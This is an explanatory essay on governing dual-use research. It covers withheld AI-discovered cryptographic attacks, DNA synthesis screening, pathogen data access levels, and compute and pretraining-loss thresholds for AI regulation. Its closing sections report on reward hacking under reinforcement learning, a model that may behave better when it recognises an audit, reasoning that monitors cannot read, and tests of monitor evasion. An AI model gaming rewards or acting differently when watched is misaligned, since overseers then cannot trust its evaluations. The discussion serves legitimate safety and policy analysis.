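The argument returned when AI models became good at advanced mathematics. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described attacks on a proposed digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Anthropic published the attacks because neither affected any system in use.

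On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the US government first. On 2 December the White House's cyber office and two security agencies (ONCD, NSA, and CISA) had said in a joint statement that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Officials urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer methods that are designed to resist quantum computers and are not affected by these weaknesses.

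The companies seem to be applying a reasonable and fairly narrow test, withholding an attack from publication only if something important depends on the scheme. This is closer to a capability-based definition than to a ban on a topic, and it doesn't restrict the research itself.

The NSA reportedly wants to go further. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report based on two unnamed sources, describes a pause in this work at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at the agency's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had almost stopped in November. The NSA was also considering security clearances for people doing sensitive cryptography work, a first look at significant findings, and limits on commercial users' ability to find weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who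 would enforce them. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) likened the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime and reported a fear that China would steal the findings. The risk of theft is the best argument for restricting research as well as publication, because a method cannot be stolen if nobody has developed it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about code-breaking. Others think the pause is a mistake. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supports careful disclosure but not slower discovery, since cryptographers trust a system only after many people have tried and failed to break it. Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, also co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert quoted by Geo News, expects foreign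 companies to do the research that Americans cannot.

The Corson panel's last condition is the relevant one here. If only American companies can find these weaknesses, a pause could keep the weaknesses hidden. One of the Reuters sources said that the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are about 90 days behind. A lead in general ability is not the same as a lead in code-breaking, but if these figures are roughly right, the pause cannot last long before it starts to help the people it is meant to hold back. Two American companies have also found weaknesses separately, which is some evidence that any laboratory with a good enough model could make similar discoveries.

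A ban on cryptography research by AI would also be hard to define. The agencies attributed the new code-breaking ability to models that can solve previously unsolved math problems. A model working on number theory may find a better way to factor large numbers, which would threaten RSA, even if no one asked it about cryptography.

### China's draft controls on AI technology

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but not letting foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. It exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry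 said most AI technology would stay freely exportable and listed preventing misuse among its aims. Companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption reflects the fact that a licence cannot bring back what anyone can already download. It also makes the rule easier to follow, because a company can check whether a paper or a model is public. But like NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research, it depends on openness rather than hazard, so a dangerous method in a published paper is exempt, while a harmless one that a company has kept to itself may need a licence. Anyone can download many of the strongest Chinese models, so much of what a misuse rule would need to cover may already be outside this one. The treatment of remote access leaves another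 gap, because a person can get a harmful answer from a model without owning a copy of it.

### How long a secret lasts

A knowledge-based rule can act earlier than any other kind, before there is an organism to contain or a model to test. How much this is worth depends on how soon someone else makes the same discovery. Suppose that n other groups are able to find a result, and that each has an independent chance p of finding it in a given year. The chance that nobody has found it after t years is:

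chance that the secret survives = (1 − p)^(n × t)

If ten such groups each have a 10% chance per year of finding the weakness, the secret has a 59% chance of lasting six months, a 35% chance of lasting a year and about a 0.5% chance of lasting five years. These numbers are only illustrative, and real groups are not independent, since they read the same papers and use similar tools. Announcing that a weakness exists also raises each group's chance of finding it, because other groups then know that a search will succeed. Better AI models probably raise both that chance and the number of groups.

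Secrecy is therefore most useful when someone can use the delay to remove the danger. This is possible in cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to post-quantum methods by the middle of 2027, and once most of the internet has done the same, the withheld attacks will matter much less, although an attacker could still use them to read messages recorded before the change. Delay can similarly allow time to repair ordinary software flaws. With H5N1 there was no comparable repair to wait for, so thousands of researchers in many countries would have had to keep the redacted details secret indefinitely.

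People arguing for secrecy usually cite nuclear weapons, and secrecy probably did slow some weapons programmes. But a group that knows how a bomb works still needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and comparatively easy to guard.

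## Watching biological inputs: synthetic DNA and pathogen data

Biology has no close equivalent of plutonium, because microbes copy themselves and many of the dangerous ones occur in nature. But biologists buy some inputs that are difficult to make and come from fairly few suppliers, and regulators have concentrated on these. The most important is synthetic DNA. Some researchers now want to add a second input, the experimental data used to train AI models for biology.

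Rules about inputs are easier to enforce than rules about knowledge because a company can count, record and refuse orders. One supplier may also serve thousands of laboratories, so a government can reach all of them by regulating that supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, call synthetic DNA and RNA an outstanding chokepoint for governing biotechnology.

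### What a DNA provider checks

A biologist who needs a gene can order it online by submitting its sequence. The sequence is a string of letters, each standing for one nucleotide, the basic unit of DNA. The provider needs the sequence to make the DNA, so it can check the sequence first.

Jassi Pannu described the usual procedure in *Bioinfohazards*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Software first compares the order with sequences of concern, genetic sequences that a screening rule treats as able to contribute to serious harm. If it finds a match, a human expert decides whether the match matters. The provider also checks who placed the order, whether that person regularly works with the organism, and whether the company has dealt with the same issue before.

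The customer check matters most in unclear cases. DNA from a dangerous virus is an ordinary purchase for a vaccine laboratory but a strange one for a detergent company. A customer's identity and past work are evidence of its purpose, which the provider can't observe.

Pannu estimated in March 2026 that about 80% of companies already screened their orders voluntarily. Monrad and colleagues set a target of more than 80% for 2030, but the two figures probably measure different things. To meet the target, companies must screen customers as well as orders, and the target also covers makers of benchtop synthesisers, machines that produce DNA in the customer's laboratory.

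### Listing organisms or classifying functions

A provider's software needs a definition of a sequence of concern. The older approach uses a list of named pathogens and toxins, usually those that a government already regulates, and treats DNA as suspicious if it comes from something on the list. The newer approach is based on what the sequence does, such as whether it helps a microbe cause disease.

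A list is easy to check, but it produces both false alarms and misses. A dangerous bacterium shares many genes with harmless relatives, because both need them to grow and divide, so a screen based only on names would flag a lot of harmless DNA. It would also miss a harmful gene from an unlisted organism. The 2024 American screening framework reduced false alarms through exceptions. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) explained to providers that a sequence counted as a sequence of concern if its best match was to a regulated organism or toxin, unless an identical sequence also occurred in an unregulated one. Providers could also exempt sequences that met this definition but posed no known risk. To reduce misses, the framework included a planned move towards screening by function and a request that providers try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or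 toxicity, whatever organism they came from.

Classifying by function would be the better rule if anyone could do it reliably. The National Academies' *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010) concluded that regulators could not feasibly build an accurate oversight system on predictions, made from an organism's sequence, of whether it would be dangerous. (Select agents are the pathogens and toxins on the main American list.) Whether a microbe causes disease depends on many genes working together and on the host, so its sequence alone was not enough to tell.

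The committee thought two more modest systems were feasible with the technology of the time. One would use sequences to decide whether an organism belongs with a listed agent, which would define the list's boundaries more precisely without predicting anything. This is useful once people can build organisms that differ slightly from every natural example, because a species name does not specify how different an organism must be before the list no longer covers it. The other system would put a "yellow flag" on sequences of concern. A flag would bring guidance and extra oversight, as an extension of ordinary laboratory safety, but would not put the sequence under the select agent rules.

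The finding about prediction is sixteen years old and looks less secure than it did. AI design tools have written complete genomes for working bacterial viruses, so models evidently learn something about function from sequence. But designing a working virus is a different task from predicting how a virus would behave in people. Screening still relies heavily on what researchers have recorded about known sequences, and those records are hard to turn into a screening rule. *Annotation of Functions of Sequences of Concern* says that separating the functions involved in disease from unproblematic ones is not simple, though some people have suggested that existing pathogen databases would be enough.

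*The Case for Limiting ‘Sequences of Concern’* (Godbold, Ternus and colleagues, 2025) proposes a compromise. Organism names would remain a critical part of screening, especially for viruses, but other sequences would count as concerning only if researchers had demonstrated their role in disease. Treating unstudied genes as harmless by default should prevent many false alarms, because genomes contain many such genes, but screening would miss a harmful gene until someone had shown it to be harmful.

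AI-designed proteins exposed limits in screening tools that match by similarity, and developers then updated the tools. *Innovation Enables Responsibility*, from the security organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes Google DeepMind's proof of concept for watermarking AI-generated protein designs. A watermark could show that a design came from an AI tool, but most such designs will be harmless.

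### What screening costs

Godbold and colleagues consider screening necessary but acknowledge that it costs providers money. Pannu says the cost was once a barrier but has fallen a good deal, which it had to because the software runs on every order. Neither says how much screening costs, and there are few public figures on false alarms. Some of this information may be withheld deliberately. Monrad and colleagues want companies and governments to limit what they disclose so that a bad actor can't easily tell which providers are weakest, though this also makes it harder for outsiders to judge how well screening works.

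*Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset* compares screening tools on a test set from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Such tests help a provider choose a tool, but they do not show what share of real orders it will flag, because that depends on what customers buy.

Suppose a provider receives 50,000 orders a year and its software flags 2% of them. If an expert needs an hour to resolve each flag, the 1,000 flagged orders take about half a year of one person's full-time work. Nearly all will be false alarms, which is tolerable if a flag leads only to a conversation with the customer.

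### The rules in late 2026

Screening in the United States began as voluntary. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces it from government guidance in 2010, through industry standards that companies updated in 2017, to revised guidance in 2023. In April 2024 the White House made screening a condition of federal funding for life-science research. An executive order in May 2025 directed agencies to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and the replacement took eighteen months.

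The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life-science funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesisers from certified suppliers. A certified supplier must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that NIST has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* notes that the earlier system relied mainly on suppliers' assurances that they complied. NIST will now set the standards, test the screeners, and maintain the list and algorithm that define a sequence of concern.

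New benchtop machines must block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. An institution can lose its funding immediately for violations and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The reporting rule could make false alarms more serious. The 2024 framework already asked suppliers to report suspicious orders. Verified screeners will now also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, possibly before anyone has found an innocent explanation. If most flags concern vaccine researchers, many of these reports will too. NIST has not yet standardised the procedures, and the seriousness of the problem will depend largely on how much checking they require before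 a report is sent.

The larger gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals may still buy from anyone, and suppliers that serve only them have little reason to pay for screening. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report on the policy (王, 2026), Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology says he hopes the policy will push suppliers to screen all their customers anyway. Other experts in the report add that the rules for machines do not cover the many already in laboratories, and that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

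NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier. Researchers, security experts and former White House officials made a similar request in June 2026 in GEN's open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Major American synthesis companies have also endorsed legislation for the whole market. They have a commercial reason to do so, because companies that screen orders must now compete with companies that skip the expense.

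Britain published voluntary screening guidance for providers in October 2024. The European Commission proposed binding duties for suppliers in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compares these efforts and New Zealand's with the American ones, and suggests that trade may spread screening more than diplomacy does. A foreign company that wants to sell to American grantees will have to meet American standards.

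### Grading pathogen data

Pathogen data appeal to regulators for some of the same reasons as synthetic DNA. The most worrying kind links changes in a virus to changes in its behaviour, and few groups produce it because doing so takes a laboratory, money and expertise. But data are much easier to copy than DNA is to make. As Axios noted, nobody can recall high-risk data once they are on the open web, and other people can use them to retrain a model whose developer had left such data out of its training.

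The five Biosecurity Data Levels that Bloomfield and colleagues proposed in February 2026 would apply only to newly created data. Existing data would stay open, partly because open data speed up research and partly because restricting them now would achieve little. The levels are unrelated to the biosafety levels that laboratories use for physical containment.

A dataset's level reflects how much it is expected to contribute to a model's dangerous abilities. In practice, this depends on which viruses the data describe and which properties they record. A genome sequence alone ranks low, while measurements that link particular genetic changes to how easily a virus spreads rank high, because cells and organisms are so complicated that the genome is a poor guide to how a virus behaves.

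| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Who gets access | Examples of added security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not listed below | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Users with managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | Traits such as host range, in virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, watermarked data |
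| 3 | Traits such as transmissibility and severity, in virus families likely to infect humans | Users with approval for a stated use | Secure research environment |
| 4 | Enhanced forms of such traits, in virus families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance | As for level 3, with stricter tracking |

At levels 3 and 4, researchers would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computing service that holds the data. They would run their code there and take away only results that had passed a check. British health researchers already use a service of this kind, OpenSAFELY, to analyse patient records without seeing them. Because a trained model can retain much of the information in its training data, developers who trained a model on the most hazardous data would also not be allowed to take its weights, the numbers that make it work, out of the environment.

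Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, guesses that about 99% of biological data would stay at level 0 and that the top levels would affect perhaps a few dozen laboratories or fewer. Nobody tracks these datasets, so the real figures could be quite different. Jaime Yassif, a biosecurity specialist at NTI, considers it an open question whether controls could be limited to data on human pathogens or would have to cover much more. Broad controls would hinder AI development, since the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that developers build the most competitive AI systems on enormous volumes of general data.

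Bloomfield and colleagues considered why researchers resent this sort of rule. The US National Institutes of Health controls access to human genetic data, and its committees can take months to answer a request. Scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary, and appealing is difficult or impossible. Under the proposal, the lead researcher would classify a dataset before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, though the number of days is not specified. A new, independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules and review the more worrying types of experiment. Researchers could appeal decisions to an independent body. Unlike the American policy on synthetic DNA, the rules would bind all scientists, whoever funded their work.

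The wording of the levels seems to be the weakest part of the proposal. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen, which they consider vague. But their own levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn certain properties. They recognise that this is only a start, and want the Board to specify viral families, types of data and quantities. Until it does, the proposal defines data by the capabilities it could give a model, so somebody has to predict what a model will learn before it is trained.

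### Would data controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?

A University of Virginia researcher who admires the proposal tested it against the start of the COVID-19 pandemic in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Within weeks of the first genome's release on 10 January 2020, laboratories around the world were studying how the new virus attached to human cells. Much of the early research, including work on how mutations helped the virus escape antibodies, might have fallen under level 3 or 4. Vaccine designers at Moderna and BioNTech were using the early data before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March.

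Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed that policymakers lift the restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. The Virginia researcher replies that this exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. In January 2020, an expert panel would have had to judge the outbreak's importance before anyone knew how far the virus would spread, and the panel might not even have met yet.

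This objection is stronger for the later measurements than for the genome. A genome alone would be at level 1, where Pannu says a legitimate researcher needs little more than an account. But even a small obstacle could have mattered, because the Chinese researcher who released the first genome did so without asking the government's permission, and a requirement to use a controlled repository might have given officials a reason to hold it back.

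Vaccine designers also depended on earlier research on the related SARS virus, which had shown that the spike protein on the virus's surface was important, so they knew to target it. Those data were public and would remain so under the proposal. But some of the equivalent research before the next pandemic will be new, and the rules could place it at level 3. An exception that covered only the outbreak virus would not release data on its relatives. Approved laboratories would already have access, but a group new to the field would have to apply during an emergency.

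The best fix is probably to make the exception automatic, so that restrictions lapse after some observable event and a panel has to act to restore them. Choosing the event is difficult. The World Health Organization declared an international emergency on 30 January 2020, twenty days after the genome appeared. A first cluster of human cases would have triggered the exception soon enough, but such clusters are more common than pandemics, and the data released each time would stay public permanently.

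### What input rules miss

Neither kind of rule reveals a person's purpose. A provider's customer check comes closest, but it mainly establishes that the customer has a suitable job, and someone with such a job may still intend harm. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died before any trial. If the FBI was right, the sender was someone whose employer and field of work would have easily satisfied a customer check.

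Other hazardous work uses no controlled input. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, also quoted by 王, worries that a policy centred on synthetic DNA leaves other routes open, because biologists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. The Australian mousepox researchers used materials routine in their field, so a supplier checking their orders against a list of dangerous human pathogens would have had little reason to question them.

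The data levels have a similar gap, since they are based on the assumption that a model needs measurements of a dangerous property to learn about it. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will replicate and spread, and that their framework would need revision if models could generalise well enough from such limited data. Controls on the most sensitive measurements would then protect much less, and regulators would have to look at the models themselves or the computing power used to train them.

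## Computing power and training loss as measures in machine learning

Several AI laws already use computing power to decide which models need attention. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. The developer can log it directly. An outsider can estimate it from N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data:

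C ≈ 6 × N × D

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. For each parameter, predicting a token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N should include only the parameters used.

A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about:

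6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

This is above the line that the European Union uses and below the one in California.

### What the legal thresholds trigger

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk". The developer of the example model would therefore have to notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold. The Commission has been able to fine developers for breaches since August 2026.

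California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the example model. A developer that releases a model above this threshold must publish a report on it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If the developer's annual revenue is also above $500 million, it must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

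These laws require testing and disclosure when a model crosses a threshold, but none of them forbids training a large model. A false alarm therefore takes staff time and some money, which a company able to train such a model can usually spare.

### The case for counting operations

Compute does well on several of the tests for a workable definition. It is a number, and developers know the model size N and the amount of training data D before training starts, so they can tell in advance whether a rule will apply. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, gives the usual argument that computing power is scarce, centralised and trackable by regulators. If one advanced chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁶ operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. Few organisations own that many, and a data centre of that size is hard to hide.

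A compute threshold also exempts small research projects. A university group that trains a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens uses about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly 17,000 times less than the European threshold, so nobody has to read the group's proposals or judge its purpose. The threshold reduces the monitored pool in the base-rate calculation from many thousands of models to a small number and places almost no burden on the people outside it.

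This argument assumes that dangerous ability requires a lot of computing power, which is less true every year.

### How the measure ages

Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that lets developers reach the same capability with less computing power. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. If that continues, the compute needed to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will fall like this:

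compute needed after t years = 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ

After three years it is 10²⁶ ÷ 216, or about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. The earlier example used 29,000 chips, but 1,000 of them could do this many operations in about two weeks. The rate is uncertain, but even at threefold a year the figure would be 3.7 × 10²⁴, below the European threshold.

A regulator could keep lowering the threshold. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ operations, 机器之心 reports. At a rate of sixfold a year, a tenfold cut offsets about fifteen months of progress. A threshold that fell fast enough to keep covering the same capability would reach the university group's 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a little under seven years. The trend may not last that long, but regulators already face a tradeoff between missing more dangerous models each year with a fixed threshold and covering more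 harmless research with a falling one.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had typically been too high. According to 机器之心, Kaplan also thinks that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even with no limit on its internal research. Developers would still need a lot of compute for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning, but the size of one training run would no longer indicate how capable the resulting model is.

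A commenter replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, points out that the word "most" leaves open the possibility that Anthropic's largest models used more computing power. California's threshold may therefore still catch the strongest Claude models. backslashN worries more about international agreements, some of which would let researchers publish better training methods on the assumption that inspectors could watch every computing cluster large enough to use them. If frontier training fits on much smaller clusters, inspectors would have many more places to watch.

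Three other practices weaken the link between training compute and capability. One is the training that follows pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In one form of this later training, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its capabilities index rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before, a speedup that began roughly when developers turned to RL and to models that reason at length. California's law counts operations used for RL, and Anthropic's under-10²⁶ figure includes them, but an outsider's 6ND estimate leaves them out.

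Developers and users can also use more computing power when a model is answering. A model that writes out a long chain of reasoning often solves problems that it would get wrong if it answered at once. On many tests, a hundredfold increase in this computation has raised scores from about 20% to about 80%. Predicting a token takes about 2N operations, so if the example model wrote a million tokens on one problem, it would use about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations, or one part in 45 million of its training compute. The thresholds don't include this computation, and the user decides how much of it to use after the developer has released the model.

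A developer can also train a new model on a stronger model's outputs, which researchers call distillation. The new model learns from good answers, so it can need far less training than the stronger one did. The AI Act's preamble counts the operations used to generate training data, but these can be few. The example model could write 100 billion tokens with about 4 × 10²² operations, around 0.2% of what its own training took. Someone could therefore build a capable model with well under the threshold amount of computing by using the outputs of a model trained with far more than that amount.

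### Measuring what training achieved

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure on 22 November 2026. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that most of the abilities of modern AI come from training a predictor on an enormous amount of data, so developers should track how good the predictor is. The measure is pretraining loss. To calculate it, a developer takes text that the model has not seen and records the probability, p, that the model gave to each token that actually came next. For T tokens:

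loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

A lower training loss means that the model predicts its training text better. A model that always gave the correct token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. A loss of zero would require perfect prediction, which is impossible for real text because some of it is unpredictable. Researchers often express loss as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" means the same thing as loss.

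OpenAI measured 13 of its models on code from its own codebase. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the last model.

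Loss should track capability better than compute does because it reflects algorithmic progress. A developer that finds cleaner data or a better training method will get a lower loss from the same number of operations, and a loss rule, unlike a compute rule, will distinguish the new model from the old one. A loss limit also avoids the main weakness of the legal thresholds, which need revising each time methods improve.

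机器之心 reports Pachocki's other reasons. One number summarises a wide range of abilities, it does not hit a ceiling as many benchmarks do, and a developer can measure it before RL begins. Developers might also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has thought to test for. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

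Pachocki proposes common limits, based on loss and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One sufficient advance, for example, would be a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times faster. According to 机器之心, OpenAI already has an unreleased model with a loss of 0.732. At the recent pace, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in ten or eleven weeks, so a limit near 0.70 would have to be set soon.

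Developers would first have to agree on how to measure loss. Anthropic's published figures for its released models run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, and its best unreleased model is at 0.225. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, explains that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Smaller pieces are easier to predict one at a time, which lowers the average loss per token, so these figures do not mean that Anthropic's models predict text three times as well as OpenAI's. If a 1,000-word passage has a total loss of 1,200, a developer that splits it into 1,200 tokens will report 1.0, and one that splits it into 1,600 will report 0.75.

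The problem of measuring loss consistently seems fixable. A developer can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. Choosing the limit is harder, because a regulator can measure a model's loss exactly and still not know which abilities it implies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding writer on AI risk, as observing that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

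### Kaplan's objections

Kaplan welcomed the proposal, published Anthropic's training losses in reply and called loss an excellent research tool. But he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit, the first being that it doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's models show how large those gains can be. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index combines results from many benchmarks on a common scale of difficulty, so it can compare models that were not all tested on the same benchmarks.

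| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A training loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. Three successive Claude Sonnet models also had nearly the same loss, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of the company's progress in that period came after pretraining. For most of the time since 2023, a loss limit would have been a poor guide to what OpenAI's models could do.

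A limit could still have an effect. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* covers 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 whose weights anyone can download. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's capability score from its loss and release date, and it accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise for the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same holds elsewhere, capping loss could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

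Ivanov is unsure that it holds for the leading companies' closed models. A cap would also stop developers' researchers from improving pretraining, so many would presumably switch to RL, and progress at a fixed loss would speed up. The 52% comes from a period when nobody had a reason to make that switch.

Kaplan's next objection is that developers could game training loss. Larsen and colleagues give a deliberately silly example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its loss is infinite, because it gives zero probability to tokens that do occur, but it could be extremely capable. An auditor would notice that at once. Subtler changes to the training objective might also raise the loss without weakening the finished model, and some could have innocent reasons, so it may be unclear what counts as gaming. According to 机器之心, Kaplan argues that a worse loss barely hurts a developer's business,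 because customers do not pay for low loss. A developer would have to damage its product or lie about it to get a worse capability score.

Kaplan's last objection is that limiting only pretraining would push developers towards heavier RL, which he considers more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of RL tasks, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to maximise its score instead of doing what its developers wanted. As evidence, Kaplan cites four Claude models that went through later training together. In automated audits for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the most capable 2.67, with the other two in between.

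Four models is a small sample, and the most capable one was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better only because it was being audited. Kaplan accepts that this evidence is preliminary. On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which gives monitors less to read. Kaplan thinks monitoring models will improve along with the models they watch, which is plausible, but nobody has shown that they will keep up.

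Larsen and colleagues add that under almost any limit of this kind, researchers can keep discovering better training methods without using them at full scale. A spy could steal the methods, and a company that broke its promise could use them all at once and catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance, because even a temporary delay provides extra time and developers could amend a weak standard later. They would like it more if it also restricted research on pretraining methods, but that would require somebody to sort a company's computing by type of research, which is much harder than checking the training loss.

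According to 机器之心, Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores taken after all training is finished, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI research and how much of that work people still oversee. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's, so they could examine unreleased models. Developers would also wait some days before using a new internal model for AI research. This combination is harder to game than loss alone, but it lacks much of the simplicity that made loss attractive, since several of the measures depend on judgement.

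### Large from small, or dangerous from harmless

Neither computing power nor training loss indicates a model's subject matter. A training run of 10²⁶ operations could produce a general assistant or a very good weather model. Specialised models can fall far below the computing thresholds. Evo 2, a genome model released in 2025, has 40 billion parameters and was trained on about 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, using about 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a quarter of the European threshold, although a model that designs genomes is closer to biosecurity researchers' concerns than most chatbots are.

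President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI tried to allow for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for models in general and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequence data. Evo 2 would have exceeded the lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The lower threshold was a sensible idea, but it identified biological models by their training data and used compute only to separate the larger ones from the smaller ones.

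Loss looks more promising here because a developer can measure it on any text, including text about a single hazardous field, though the result would mostly show how good the model was at predicting text in general. This is what one would expect if the same methods improve every ability at once. Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and miscellaneous data rose and fell together so closely that it hardly mattered which he used. Losses on individual datasets agreed less well, so a subject-specific loss might carry some extra information, and a model that predicted virology papers unusually well might deserve a closer look.

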